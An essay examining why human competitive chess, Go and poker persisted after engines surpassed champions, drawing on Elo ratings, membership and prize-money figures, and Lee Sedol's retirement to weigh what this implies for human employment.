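# Why superhuman game engines did not end human competitive chess, Go and poker, and what that says about future demand for human work

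## The defeat of human champions and the argument drawn from it

Computer programs now play chess, Go and poker better than the best people do, but people still enter tournaments and follow champions in all three games, and a small number make a living from playing. Writers and technology executives cite this as grounds for hope about employment, arguing that if professional chess players kept their work, other workers may too. Whether that follows depends on why human competition survived. There are several possible reasons, and some of them give people in other jobs, such as accountants, little reason to expect the same outcome.

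### Three defeats

An engine is a program that plays a game, such as Stockfish in chess or KataGo in Go. It is superhuman if it is reliably stronger than the best human players under normal match conditions. Reliability is part of the definition because the famous matches were short and the first was close.

Garry Kasparov held the world chess title from 1985 to 2000. In *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), he recalled playing thirty-two chess computers at once at an exhibition in Hamburg in 1985 and winning every game. In February 1996 he lost a game to Deep Blue, IBM's chess supercomputer, but won the match 4–2. Deep Blue won the rematch, held in Manhattan from 3 to 11 May 1997, by 3.5–2.5. According to *Deep Blue*, IBM's history of the project, no computer had previously beaten a reigning world champion in a match under standard tournament time controls. The machine relied on brute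 force, evaluating 200 million positions a second. *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* records that the auditorium for the rematch held up to 500 people, that most of the audience paid $25 a game to watch on closed-circuit television, and that five of the six rounds sold out.

Kasparov's 1997 loss by one point over six games does not make the engine superhuman in the sense above, and IBM closed the project without a third match. In 2003 Kasparov tied serious matches against two commercial programs. By 2010 he could write that a $50 program for a home computer would crush most grandmasters, the holders of the highest title in chess. Engines therefore became reliably superior some years after the first defeat.

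Computers took longer to beat the best humans at Go. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 lines by 19, and try to surround territory. Go has so many possible moves that a program that counts ahead as Deep Blue did comes nowhere near professional strength. AlphaGo, from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, learned to play through deep learning (training large neural networks on data) and reinforcement learning (improving by trial and error). It beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in Seoul between 9 and 15 March 2016. Google described Lee, who held 18 world titles, as the best player of the past decade, and reported that the win surprised AlphaGo's own makers. Lee won the fourth game with a move that, according to AlphaGo's data, a human had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing. Even superhuman Go engines can still lose to humans, as PC Gamer reported in *Go grandmaster becomes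 first human to win series against advanced AI engine*.

Poker differs from chess and Go because the players hold hidden cards, so a program must bluff and allow for bluffs. On 30 January 2017 Libratus, a program by Tuomas Sandholm and Noam Brown, finished a 120,000-hand contest against four leading professionals with a lead of $1,766,250 in chips, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*. Sandholm and Brown judged the margin, nearly $15 a hand, too large for luck to explain. *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, their paper, covers only the form of the game with two players ("heads-up") who may bet everything at any time ("no-limit"), while most casino poker seats more than two. The programs that poker players use are mostly solvers, which compute near-unexploitable strategies for people to study away from the table.

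### How far ahead the engines are

Chess has a standard measure of strength, the Elo rating, which takes its name from the physicist Arpad Elo. A win scores 1, a draw one half and a loss 0. If a player's opponent has a rating *d* points higher, the player's expected score per game is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

Equal players have *d* = 0 and expect half a point each. A player 200 points behind expects about 0.24, and one 400 points behind expects 1/11, or 0.09. After each game, both ratings move in proportion to the difference between the actual and expected scores, so the rating of a player who keeps scoring more than expected rises until the expected scores match the results.

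In *Superhuman intelligence already exists*, the cognitive scientist Tom Stafford compares chess ratings. A beginner might be rated about 1000 and a strong club player 1800. Kasparov was rated 2795 when he lost to Deep Blue. The highest rating any human has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882, and the best engines are rated above 3600.

If Carlsen at his peak rating of 2882 played an engine rated 3650, the 768-point gap would give him an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(768/400)), or about 1/84.2 per game. He would score roughly one point in 84 games, for example by winning one or drawing two and losing the rest. An amateur rated 2114 would have the same expected score against Carlsen.

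The Elo formula can also convert a match score into a rating lead. Deep Blue's 3.5–2.5 win over Kasparov corresponds to a lead of about 58 points, and AlphaGo's 4–1 win to about 240. Five or six games are far too few to establish a rating, but Deep Blue's lead was plainly much smaller than the modern engine's lead over Carlsen.

The figure of one in 84 is only an illustration, though nobody seriously doubts that the engine would win. Human ratings come from games between humans and engine ratings from games between engines, and very few recent games connect the two pools. The formula uses only rating differences, so adding 100 points to every engine's rating would not change any prediction about games between engines. But if engine ratings are 100 points too high relative to human ratings, Carlsen would be expected to score one point in 48 games.

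### From chess to jobs

People went on valuing human play after machines overtook the champions. The argument drawn from this is a forecast that they will also go on paying for human work after machines overtake the workers.

The first step is persuasive largely because predictions of chess's decline proved wrong. Kasparov remembers many doomsday scenarios after 1997 in which the public lost interest in chess. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, recalled commentators saying that Deep Blue's victory would be the end of chess. In the same remarks, reported by Telangana Today, he said that chess has never been more popular and that almost no one watches two AIs play each other. Kasparov also said in MIT Technology Review's *I Was There When AI Mastered Chess* (2022) that humans play each other "more than ever", although the phone in everyone's pocket is now stronger than Deep Blue.

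Stafford sets out both steps most clearly. He begins with the fear that AI will take people's jobs, tells his readers not to panic, and points to chess, where superhuman intelligence has been ordinary for decades. Chess thrives, he argues, because people like playing it and care about the particular humans who strive at it. He extends the point to live music, which survived recording, and to novels. He concludes that meaningful activities will stay meaningful whether or not a machine can do them. This does not answer the fear about jobs, because an activity can keep all its meaning while fewer people earn a living from it. Stafford partly concedes this when he says that job losses will come from value choices that people make collectively.

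Kasparov's record on the second step of the argument is mixed. In *A Machine Beat Me at Chess. I'm Still Rooting for AI*, an essay of 17 September, Kasparov (2026) jokes that he was the first knowledge worker of the AI era to lose his job to a machine, but he went on playing professionally until 2005, and no tournament organiser ever offered Deep Blue his place. His case for optimism in that essay draws on safer self-driving cars, early cancer detection and personalised cancer vaccines. These are reasons to want good machines, but they give no reason to expect people to prefer human workers, and self-driving cars are if anything an example of people preferring the machine. Six years earlier, in an interview that The Next Web (2020) covered, he said that jobs that train people to act like computers were of course in danger, and his remedy was to create new jobs that use human strengths.

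Others reject the second step. *Autonomy in chess vs markets* (2024) criticises Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, for bringing up chess when an interviewer asked whether AI would remain a tool. It argues that chess lacks opportunity costs, meaning what a person gives up by choosing one option over another. Nobody needs the moves of a chess game for anything, so no one is poorer when an organiser seats two humans instead of two engines, even though the moves are worse. But a firm that keeps a human on a task that a machine does better gives up output, while its competitors may not.

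In *The Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier finds chess a useful analogy but applies it to only some work. If an AI were demonstrably better at telling whether a tumour is cancerous, he writes, a patient would choose it "in a second". He would keep for humans the decisions that depend on judgement, such as those about justice. His test is whether the buyer wants a correct answer or wants a person to have decided, and for a large share of paid work the buyer wants a correct answer.

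### Playing, watching and earning

"Chess is thriving" can mean that many people play it, watch it, or make a living from it. These claims often appear together, but they have very different implications for jobs.

Playing for pleasure is the easiest kind of play to explain. In *How can humans prosper in the AI era?*, Polgar and Rubik (2026), the strongest woman in the history of chess and the inventor of the cube, defend the joy of solving a puzzle that a robot solves faster. Persuasion's *Our Deep Blue Obsolescence* makes a similar point about amateurs, who aim to play a little better than last time and start to enjoy themselves when the device is put away. These arguments are convincing but almost irrelevant to employment, because amateurs are customers, and their enjoyment no more protects paid work than hobby gardening protected farm labourers' jobs from the tractor.

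Watching comes closer to demand for paid human work, because spectators buy tickets and subscriptions and attract advertisers. But a few stars can satisfy a very large audience, so if viewers double and all follow the same ten grandmasters, the eleventh may gain nothing.

The forecast is about earning a living, and the hopeful version leaves out that software replaced some paid work in chess. Kasparov noted in 2010 that, with strong software on the family computer, a child could practise against a first-rate opponent and no longer had to start out with a paid coach. He meant this as good news, and it was for children in countries with few coaches, but it also meant that a cheap program was replacing a paid human service. The same happened to analysis. Players who want to know the best move ask an engine, and nobody pays a grandmaster extra for a less accurate answer because a human produced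 it. Even in chess, then, people used machines when they wanted a result and continued to prefer humans for the contest.

### Why it matters that the opponent is human

Online games are a good test of what a human opponent adds, because moves on a screen look the same whether a person or a program sent them. People still choose to play people. A random sample of twenty active members of the chess server Lichess averaged about 3,660 games against humans and 41 against computers. The sample is tiny, and the ratio partly reflects how the site works, since Lichess exists largely to pair humans with each other, but the direction of the preference is still hard to dispute.

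One philosophical account holds that two people at a chessboard play two games at once. One is the combinatorial game defined by the rules. The other is psychological, in which each player acts on the assumption that the other has human limits and habits, and knows that the other is assuming the same. In the twentieth game of the 1990 world championship, Kasparov offered a knight for a pawn and Anatoly Karpov declined it. When an interviewer later asked whether Karpov had trusted Kasparov's calculations or his feelings, Kasparov answered, "In my feelings." Ordinary players also play the psychological game when they expect an opponent to continue a failing attack because that opponent has already sacrificed a piece for it, or when they choose a move that will make the opponent use up time on the clock.

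The second game collapses against a known engine, even one that imitates human play perfectly. On this account, learning that the opponent is a program removes the assumptions that half of a player's skill depends on. Similarly, a footballer takes up position on the unstated assumption that nobody on the pitch can teleport. If the footballer learned that the other players could all teleport and had so far chosen not to, the skill of positioning would lose its basis, even though nothing visible had changed.

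There are simpler explanations of the same preference. Boredom with engines that always win cannot explain it, because a player can set an engine to any strength. Perhaps people want to know where they rank among other people. One objection is that everyone could play the same engine and compare scores, which would measure skill more cleanly, yet hardly anyone wants to. The objection is not decisive, because beating someone may be part of what people want from rank, and a table of scores against a machine would not provide that. The examples of psychological play are also anecdotes that players tell after the event.

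If the account is right, the experience depends on believing that the opponent is human. A program that passes for a person will therefore do until someone exposes it, so the value of human play depends on being able to check. The account also applies only where the buyer and the provider respond to each other. It may apply to teaching or negotiating, but it has no obvious application to preparing a tax return, where the client and the preparer don't respond to each other in this way.

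### Four explanations and what each predicts

The preference explanation is that human competition survived because people want to watch and play humans as such. If so, people should choose human contests even when engine contests are free. Something close to that happened in 2018. The New Atlantis described an engine championship that Chess.com ran without a break for a month, on a stream that also showed the programs' calculations. In November, the chess world watched Carlsen win the human title match in London while far stronger engines played one another in further online tournaments. The comparison is imperfect because the London match also had a world title, a long tradition and two players' life stories behind it. A better test would hold publicity and stakes equal and change only who was playing. If preference is the reason, human work should last wherever buyers care who did it,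 but how often they care and how much extra they will pay remain open questions.

The exclusion explanation is that human competition survived because rules keep machines out. Stafford jokes that after 1997 a bitter argument broke out over letting computers into the world championship. No such argument took place, because everyone took it for granted that the event was for humans, but that shared assumption is a strict rule. The explanation predicts trouble wherever machines cannot be kept out. Online games for money are the place to test this, since a hidden program there can take a player's winnings as well as spoil the fun. Preference and exclusion are hard to tell apart in a tournament hall, where the audience wants humans and the arbiters enforce it. They are easier to distinguish online, where people may still prefer human opponents but the rule is harder to enforce. For other work,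 exclusion would mean that jobs last where a law, a licence or a professional body reserves them for people, and most jobs have no such protection.

The aid explanation gives engines some of the credit because they made training, commentary and online play better or cheaper. In 2010 Kasparov called the popular comparison with people still running races in a world of cars "spurious", because cars do not help anyone run faster, whereas chess programs improve human chess. He pointed to the age of the youngest grandmasters. Bobby Fischer's 1958 record of fifteen stood until 1991, and players then broke it twenty times in under two decades. Searchable databases of old games spread in the same years, so engines cannot account for all of the change. If the aid explanation is right, the game should grow and play should improve after engines spread. These are separate predictions, because a game can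 produce better professionals while it loses amateurs. The lesson for employment is that a tool that improves workers' performance helps them as long as customers still want that performance from the workers themselves, which the rules of chess ensure they get.

The last explanation is coincidence, meaning that a game grew or shrank for reasons unrelated to engines. A hit television series or a lockdown can fill a chess site, and a change in gambling law can empty a poker room. If so, each game's turning points should follow outside events rather than the dates of the three defeats, and games with equally strong engines should have gone in different directions. A boom that began twenty years after Deep Blue would fit coincidence better than the explanation that engines helped the game. Coincidence would also weaken the hopeful argument more than any other explanation. A game that prospered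 for unrelated reasons shows that superhuman machines need not end a pastime, but it is almost no evidence of what customers in other trades will do.

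## Chess since 1997: players, audiences and prize money

Anyone can compare the growth of chess with the dates of Deep Blue's win, the pandemic and the hit television series that brought new players to the game.

### Members, ratings and titles

Most players have to join the US Chess Federation (USCF) before they can enter its rated tournaments. *USCF members by year*, a table that a forum user copied onto Chess.com, shows that membership rose 55 per cent before Deep Blue beat Kasparov, from 52,898 in 1990 to 81,808 in 1995. School chess accounts for much of that rise. Membership was higher after the match, at 85,396 in 2000 according to the table and 94,937 in January 2003, when the federation raised its dues. By October 2005 it had lost more than 14,000 members, and in 2010 it had 76,812.

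According to US Chess' *Promotional Memberships Report* (2025), membership was 94,948 in February 2020, eleven more than in January 2003. Over those seventeen years, the US population grew by about 14 per cent, and engines went from drawing matches with Kasparov to beating any human while running on a phone.

The pandemic then closed tournaments and schools, and membership fell to 51,777 in April 2021. It passed 100,000 for the first time in February 2023 (US Chess, 2023), peaked at 117,716 a year later and stood at 111,898 in June 2025. Part of that record membership came from schools and clubs buying cheap youth memberships in bulk. The federation sells these as vouchers, and it issued 4,432 in the year to May 2023 and 19,643 in the year after. Some of those children might have joined anyway, but the increase in vouchers is almost as large as the increase in members over roughly the same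 period.

The best source for the rest of the world is FIDE, the International Chess Federation, which gives Elo ratings to people who play in its tournaments. The number of rated players has grown with no obvious change of pace after Deep Blue's win. OlimpBase, an archive of FIDE's early rating lists, has 2,897 players in January 1980, 9,187 in January 1990, 24,359 in July 1997 and 39,741 in October 2001. The list grew by about 12 per cent a year in the 1980s, 14 per cent a year from 1990 to Deep Blue's win, and 12 per cent a year over the next four years. Migla, in *Rating analytics*, counted 352,234 players with a standard rating (the rating for slow games) in December 2019, which works out at 13 per cent a year since 2001.

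The pandemic boom is also hard to see in the number of rated players. *Chess Statistics Today* (Friedel, 2025) reports that 502,209 players had a standard rating in mid-2025. That is an increase of about 27,000 a year since Migla's count, slightly below the 29,517 players who joined the list in 2019. Few tournaments took place for part of that period, so growth must have been faster once they resumed.

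The list is a poor measure of how many people play in tournaments because it includes people who have stopped playing. Only 172,848 of Migla's players had entered a tournament in the previous twelve months. FIDE has also lowered the minimum rating for a place on the list. According to ChessBase's *A look at the Elo ratings in the year 2021*, six cuts between 1999 and 2012 took the minimum from 2005, roughly the level of a strong club player, to 1000, roughly that of a beginner. Some of the list's steady growth therefore comes from weaker players who were previously excluded. chessstats.app's *Top Standard Chess Players* gives a more recent total of 297,286 active players. If "active" has the same meaning there as in Migla's count, which is not certain, the number of regular tournament players has grown by about 70 per cent since 2019, and the boom did extend to tournaments.

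The number of grandmasters has also grown, but it was already growing fast. OlimpBase lists 241 in July 1987 and 576 ten years later. According to *How To Become A Grandmaster In Chess*, 774 players had earned the title by 1999 and a little over 2,000 by 2022, so the average rose from about 15 new grandmasters a year before 1999 to more than 50 a year after. Players hold the title for life, so the total awarded can hardly fall. ChessBase's *Grandmaster trends 1972-2020* records the complaint that the title has become too easy to get, though far more people now compete for it.

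### Accounts, games and people

Online chess has boomed. Chess.com reached one million members in 2010 and ten million in 2014, according to its *Chess Stats* page. It had 35 million accounts in June 2020 and more than 277 million in November 2026, according to *Chess is booming* (Averre, 2026), so about seven in eight accounts were created after June 2020. Averre credits lockdowns and *The Queen's Gambit*, a Netflix series about a chess prodigy that came out in October 2020 and ranked first in 63 countries. Smartphones made it easy for the new audience to start playing.

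The number of accounts on the site was already growing by more than 20 per cent a year between 2014 and June 2020. It then grew by more than 50 per cent a year until it passed 100 million in 2022. Between September 2025 and November 2026 it again grew by about 20 per cent a year.

Chess.com's 277 million accounts include people who played a few games in 2020 and never returned, and people who registered more than once. The number of games is a better guide to how many people play. Users played almost 2.8 billion games in the third quarter of 2026, or about 20 per account, counting each game once for each of its two players.

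Viswanathan Anand, a five-time world champion who is now FIDE's deputy president, told Averre that most of the newer fans play a couple of games a day on their phones. Someone who plays two a day plays 184 in a quarter. Since each game needs two players, about 30 million such people, or one in nine of the site's accounts, could account for every game played there. The number of players could be much higher if many people play once a week, or lower if a minority play for hours every night. Play is still increasing. *Chess Stats* gives 15 to 20 million games on a typical day in about 2025, and the 2026 figure comes to 30 million a day, unless the site has changed what it counts.

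### Where the figure of 605 million came from

In *The Grandmasters Who Never Read a Chess Book* (2026), Fraser wrote that there are now 605 million casual chess players, and he took this as evidence that people do not give up what they value when AI does it better. However, the 605 million figure dates from well before the boom.

The claim that 605 million adults play chess regularly reached the press in 2012 through *Chess Redux*, a press release from AGON, the company that then held the commercial rights to the world championship. AGON presented the number as a finding of the polling company YouGov. But in the same release its founder, Andrew Paulson, said that FIDE had given the number to the International Olympic Committee a few years earlier and that he had wanted to know if it was true.

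AGON's figure of 605 million regular chess players included anyone who had played in the past year. YouGov polled adults online in five countries, and AGON's totals for them were 6 million players in the UK, 35 million in the US, 16 million in Germany, 50 million in Russia and 85 million in India, or 192 million together. The other 413 million would have to live in countries that YouGov did not poll. AGON got the Indian total by applying the answers of 1,000 respondents to 121 million better-off Indians.

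The blogger ejh asked YouGov about the total number of players, and the company replied that it had no information about the figure's origin (*An evening with Ilya Merenzon*, 2015). When ejh told AGON's chief executive this, he called AGON's numbers a "conservative approximation". *Who'd have thought it* (2015), from the same blog, traced a claim of 700 million players to an October 2005 post by the grandmaster Susan Polgar, and concluded that the 600 million figure was probably already circulating by then. According to the chess historian Edward Winter, FIDE's president had claimed half a billion in 2002.

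Winter has collected many estimates of how many people play chess. The American figure of 30 million, for example, began in a 1953 book as the number of chess and checkers sets in homes. By 1985 it was being quoted as the number of players, and in 2006 a federation advertisement applied it to children alone. "Nobody knows, even roughly, how many people play chess", Winter writes. The figure of 605 million doesn't help in judging how engines affected the game, because people were already quoting a very similar figure in 2005.

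### Which explanation fits the dates

| | US federation members | Players on FIDE's standard list | Grandmasters on that list | Chess.com accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 52,898 | 9,187 | 301 | – |
| 1995 | 81,808 | 17,010 | 483 | – |
| July 1997 | – | 24,359 | 576 | – |
| 2000 | 85,396 | 33,383 | 692 | – |
| 2010 | 76,812 | – | – | 1 million |
| 2019–20 | 94,948 | 352,234 | – | 35 million |
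| 2025 | 111,898 | 502,209 | – | over 225 million |

Chess survived Deep Blue by every measure here, contrary to predictions. The sharpest fall between the match and the pandemic was in US membership from 2003 to 2005. Engines were pulling ahead of the champions in those years, but the federation linked the fall to higher dues.

For 23 years after the match, over-the-board chess either stayed flat, as in the US, or kept growing at the pace it had since 1980. The boom came in 2020, within months of the lockdowns and the television series, and nothing important happened to engines that year that could have set it off. The timing therefore best fits the coincidence explanation, that engines did not cause the boom.

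People who joined chess sites in 2020 could get engine analysis of their games as soon as they finished, which may be one reason so many stayed. Most of the convenience of playing online, though, came from phones and fast connections, since a site doesn't need an engine to pair two strangers.

### How engines made chess easier to watch

The case that engines helped is stronger for spectators. For *When machines take over* (2025), the Düsseldorf sociologist Anicker made an online ethnography of professional chess, studying the community through what its members post and broadcast. For three years he collected forum discussions, interviews, videos and talks by grandmasters and developers. He also assembled about 271 hours of transcribed commentary, some 2.2 million words, from five world championships and six Candidates Tournaments, which decide who challenges the champion, held between 2013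 and 2024. He searched the transcripts for words such as "engine", "computer" and "human" and read the surrounding passages to see how commentators used them.

Before live video, Anicker writes, most followers of elite chess studied the games weeks later in magazines, which only fairly strong players could enjoy. The 2013 championship had live professional commentary, but the commentators deliberately worked without engines, so viewers running one at home knew more about the position than they did. In 2014 broadcasters adopted a compromise, a bar beside the board that shows which side the engine rates as ahead and by how much, without showing commentators or viewers its recommended move. Beginners can now see immediately when a champion blunders, but the commentators still have to work out why.

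Steinar Gunderson, a Norwegian programmer who built a popular site with live analysis of Carlsen's games, similarly told The New Atlantis that chess on Norwegian television depended on having a Norwegian at the top and on computer analysis, without which it would not have the same drama.

Anicker also describes what human experts lost. Commentators base their first judgment on the evaluation bar and withdraw an opinion when the bar moves against them. To praise a move that the engine rates poorly, they call it good "practically speaking", a phrase he found 24 times. Some successful presenters are now not especially strong players, because an engine makes up for what they do not understand and their skill is in telling the story.

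In Anicker's study, one researcher chose and interpreted the passages, and the commentary comes only from the very top of the game. It starts sixteen years after Deep Blue, so there is no sample from before engines to compare it with. Commentators' words are also weak evidence of what spectators want, and the study has no figures for viewers or incomes. Anicker calls chess a useful case for building theories but warns against treating it as typical of other fields.

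### Engine championships and human championships

Engine tournaments come closest to a direct test of the preference explanation. The Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) and Chess.com's Computer Chess Championship show the best chess in the world for free. Human events are widely assumed to draw larger audiences, but no public count appears to measure viewers of both on the same basis, so the size of the gap is unknown.

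Prize money and sponsorship are indirect evidence of interest in human chess. Anicker reports that Chess.com has launched tournaments for human players with prize funds comparable to those of FIDE's most important ones. The site's engine championship needed little more than server space. In 2024 Google became the title sponsor of the human world championship, which FIDE called a first for a global technology leader. The two players were much weaker than AlphaZero, a program built by Google's sister company DeepMind that taught itself chess by playing against itself and in 2017 decisively beat Stockfish, then the strongest engine.

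The comparison is flawed because engine games also end in draws far more often than human games. AlphaZero and Stockfish drew 72 of their 100 games in 2017 and 839 of 1,000 in a rematch. Some spectators may be avoiding draws rather than machines. A better test would be to show an audience games between two engines that blunder as often as grandmasters.

Anicker's account of why people watch suggests that such a match would still not interest them, though he does not discuss one. He argues that spectators care about the players' moves because they can see that the players care, and that nobody believes winning matters to an engine. This is plausible, but he did not test it on spectators. However, an editor at Chess.com told The New Atlantis that Leela Chess Zero, an engine modelled on AlphaZero, gained many fans because it plays superhuman chess "in a human way".

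### Preparation, draws and shuffled pieces

Professionals now use engines to prepare their openings. TechSpot reports that grandmasters often play the first 10 to 20 moves from memory, along lines that both sides know to be equal. Anicker mentions a French grandmaster who faced a computer-prepared piece sacrifice 18 moves into his favourite opening. Once an opponent leaves the memorised line, a player may not know why the last move was good and may soon make a mistake.

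Many people feared that engines would lead to nothing but draws. In the 2018 title match, Carlsen and Fabiano Caruana drew all twelve slow games over more than 50 hours, and Carlsen kept his title only in the faster tie-break. TechSpot reports that draw rates at the top have risen, but The New Atlantis cites an analysis in which draws became up to three times as frequent after 1850 and then declined slightly after about 1990. Most of the increase therefore came before engines were useful to grandmasters, and it probably has more to do with players getting better and more evenly matched.

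Carlsen gave up the world title after his 2021 defence, citing a lack of motivation. Anicker adds that Carlsen had asked FIDE for more games at faster speeds and that FIDE had refused. With less time, players make more mistakes and preparation decides fewer games. Chess.com has promoted faster games for a commercial reason: casual audiences prefer short games that somebody wins.

Shuffling the pieces goes further. Bobby Fischer proposed a form of chess, now called Chess960 or freestyle chess, in which a random draw decides the order of the pieces on the back row, and both sides get the same order. The bishops must stand on squares of opposite colours and the king must stand between the rooks. There are 4 × 4 = 16 ways to place the bishops, 6 squares left for the queen and 10 ways to place the two knights on the remaining five squares. The last three squares must then hold rook, king and rook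 in that order, so there are

16 × 6 × 10 = 960

starting positions. An engine can analyse any of them, but no human can memorise openings for all 960, so the players have to think from the first move. Carlsen has become the format's best-known advocate.

Other players keep the normal starting position and look for moves that engines rate as slightly worse but that opponents have not studied. At the 2024 Candidates Tournament, the 18-year-old Rameshbabu Praggnanandhaa answered one of the oldest openings with a move that engines had long marked as inferior, and he won the game. Peter Leko, a former title challenger who was commentating, said he had not seen the move in 25 years. An engine can confirm that such a move is not too bad, but the player still has to guess what another person will find difficult.

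### Prize money and livelihoods

No one seems to have counted how many people make a living by playing chess. Friedel puts the number of grandmasters at between 1,730 and 1,800, with perhaps 700 to 1,000 still playing in tournaments at grandmaster strength. These figures are rough and may be out of date, since his 2025 ranking of countries by rated players matches Migla's numbers from 2019. But they suggest an upper limit of about 1,000 people worldwide living from playing, even if every active grandmaster did, which there is no reason to assume. Anicker argues that a growing audience lets more people live from chess, including commentators and streamers as well as players, but he gives no numbers for any of these groups.

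The prize for the world title has not grown with the popularity of chess. It was $2.5 million in 2024, and FIDE asked bidders for at least that much in 2026, out of a total budget of $8.5 million. Kasparov and Karpov played for $3 million in 1990, not adjusted for inflation. In the 2026 match between Gukesh Dommaraju and Javokhir Sindarov, each win in a slow game is worth $200,000 and the players divide the rest equally, according to World Chess. If tie-breaks decide the match, the winner receives $1.3 million and the loser $1.2 million. The championship pays two people very well every couple of years, and that number does not rise when Chess.com gains another hundred million accounts.

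Streaming has changed the finances of a few chess stars. Anicker quotes an elite player, identifiable as Hikaru Nakamura, who said during the 2024 Candidates Tournament that he "would not play" if he could not make videos about his games afterwards. Nakamura apparently earns more from his audience than from winning tournaments, so he plays tournament games partly to have material for videos. That kind of income depends on being an entertainer as well as a grandmaster, and most grandmasters are not entertainers.

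Averre writes that few games are "so globally popular yet so commercially underdeveloped". FIDE's new leaders broadly agree. The billionaire Timur Turlov, whom FIDE elected president in September 2026, says most chess has moved online, where the federation has little presence. Anand says hardly any of the new fans buy books and many have never set foot in a chess club, which leaves FIDE with few ways to reach them or sell them anything. Turlov also thinks broadcasts still bore amateurs, even with the evaluation bar. He wants a FIDE login that carries an official rating from one site to another, more sponsors, and AI graphics that show casual viewers the threats a grandmaster is considering. Anand expects that people who play on their phones will still want to know who the best player in the world is. If he is right, the championship match will benefit most.

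## Go since 2016: professionals, sponsors and players

Lee Sedol's defeat in 2016 showed that a computer could beat a top Go player, as Kasparov's had shown for chess, but superhuman engines reached ordinary players much sooner in Go. According to Lee Ha-young's *I'll Challenge It with Two Stones* (2026), Korean professionals train with KataGo, a free program by the American researcher David Wu, more than with any other engine. KataGo also supplies the live winning percentages on Korean Go broadcasts. Professional Go has continued, but without a boom like the one in chess.

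### Who pays the professionals

Most of a Go professional's income comes from sponsors rather than ticket sales, and each of the three main Go countries has its own kind of sponsor.

In Japan, newspapers pay for the leading titles and print the games. The Yomiuri sponsors the Kisei title, the Asahi the Meijin and the Mainichi the Honinbo. The Nihon Ki-in, the largest association of Japanese professionals, runs tournaments as a public-benefit activity. Its *Business Report for Fiscal 2016* (2017) and *Business Report for Fiscal 2024* (2025) also list the same three businesses: diplomas for amateurs, property, and books and other goods. Diplomas and books sell only if amateurs keep playing, so the association needs them as well as the newspapers.

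Korea modelled its professional Go system on Japan's. The Korea Times (2016) dates the Korean system to the 1950s, after the player Cho Nam-chul returned from training in Japan. Companies are now the main sponsors. The noodle maker Nongshim, for example, sponsors a team event in which Korea, China and Japan each field five players. *If Even I Lose, It's Over* (Kim Ri-won, 2026) explains that the winner of each game plays the next opponent and the loser drops out. Nongshim is paying for a contest between nations, which two engines could not easily provide.

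The Korea Baduk (Go) Association also pays its professionals welfare allowances. Kim Jinhwan, writing in the *Journal of Go Studies*, found that the funding sources were inflexible and that the association distributed the money unequally. He proposed, among other remedies, raising a research allowance in line with inflation. Professionals who rarely win prizes therefore depend more on the association's finances than on what spectators like.

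In China, the state backed Go before companies did. The game had long been an art form there when the government redefined it as a sport in 1956, according to Zhao (2023) in *Two Faces of Socialist Weiqi, 1956-1966* (weiqi is the Chinese name for Go). A national training squad followed in 1961 under the patronage of Chen Yi, a marshal and senior minister. Chinese and Korean professionals also play in leagues for teams backed by companies or cities.

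### Prize money before and after AlphaGo

Prize money is easier to track for individual titles than as a total across three currencies. The Ing Cup, an international event held every four years, paid its first winner $400,000 in 1989 and paid the same in 2024. Inflation removed more than half of the prize's value over that period, and the decline began long before AlphaGo.

The Honinbo, Japan's oldest title, was cut much more sharply. From the 2024 edition, the winner's prize fell from 28 million yen to 8.5 million, and the final shrank from seven games to five. Sales of Japanese newspapers have fallen by nearly half since 2000, leaving papers with less to spend on Go, so these cuts, eight years after AlphaGo, don't necessarily show that sponsors had stopped valuing human champions.

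People complained about Korean sponsorship soon after the AlphaGo match. In an online discussion from December 2016, *Korean go sponsorship in trouble?*, one player passed on reports that Go schools were declining because young people preferred video games, and said that players' game fees had been cut some time earlier. This is hearsay, but the player attributed the trouble to sponsors losing young customers and did not mention engines.

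Shin Jinseo, the world number one, has nevertheless earned more from Go than any other Korean player. By November 2026 his career winnings had reached about 11 billion won, or over $7 million, passing Park Junghwan's total (Kwon, 2026, *Shin Jinseo, Who Has Earned 11 Billion Won from Go*). He averaged nearly 800 million won a year over 14 years as a professional. He was in his mid-teens when AlphaGo beat Lee, so most of the money must have come afterwards.

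His record shows that sponsors still pay the best human player well, but not that professional Go as a whole has grown. One player who wins most of the big events can set a record even if total prize money doesn't grow. Career totals also favour recent players because they aren't adjusted for inflation.

### Lee Sedol's retirement

Lee Sedol turned professional at twelve and resigned from the Korea Baduk Association in 2019, when he was 36. According to Asia Economy's *Lee Sedol* (2024), he ended his 25-year career with a match against an AI.

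He has given much the same reason ever since. In June 2020 he said on Korean television that AlphaGo had influenced his decision and that he would not become a professional if he could live his life again. According to Kim Seul-gi's *Lee Sedol*, he had learned Go as a kind of scholarship and art, and the arrival of AI made him question its value. In 2024 he told the New York Times that losing to AI meant "my entire world was collapsing", as quoted in The Decoder's *Former Go champion Lee Sedol still seems to be struggling*. The same year he compared learning from engines to looking at the answer sheet, according to Asia Economy's *It Felt Like Playing Tennis Against a Wall*.

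Lee gave his fullest account in an August 2026 interview, *I Too Lost My Job to AI* (Yeon, 2026). He laughed as he called himself the first person to lose his job in the AI era. He had expected to advance the technique of the game and show other players a way forward. Once he had to understand and follow what AI did, he could no longer do that, and being a professional lost its meaning for him. He said he would still accept the AlphaGo match if he could go back, because it was an honour to be the first, though he regretted preparing so little.

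Lee now teaches at a Korean university and has written books and designed board games, but he told Yeon that he was still looking for his main occupation. *10 years ago, he beat AlphaGo* (Lee Yoon-seo, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the broadcaster KBS announced *Unemployed Lee Se-dol*, a five-part series in which he tries jobs that AI cannot yet do, including washing skyscraper windows and delivering yogurt drinks.

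Lee did not lose his job in the usual sense, and neither did Kasparov, who jokes that he did. Lee retired while he could still enter tournaments. He was also older than most of his strongest rivals, so he might have stopped within a few years anyway.

But Lee's account describes a loss that figures on employment and pay would not show. Champions used to both win games and discover how people should play them. Engines took over the discovery. The public still wanted human champions, but Lee cared less about winning than about discovery. Shin grew up with engines and thrived. If Lee's experience is a guide to other work, some people will leave jobs that customers still want them to do, because a machine has taken over the part they found worthwhile.

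### Shin Jinseo against KataGo

In July 2026 Shin played three games against KataGo to mark ten years since the AlphaGo match. He began every game with a large head start, lost the first and won the other two. PC Gamer's headline called him the first human to win a series against an advanced engine, but didn't mention the head start.

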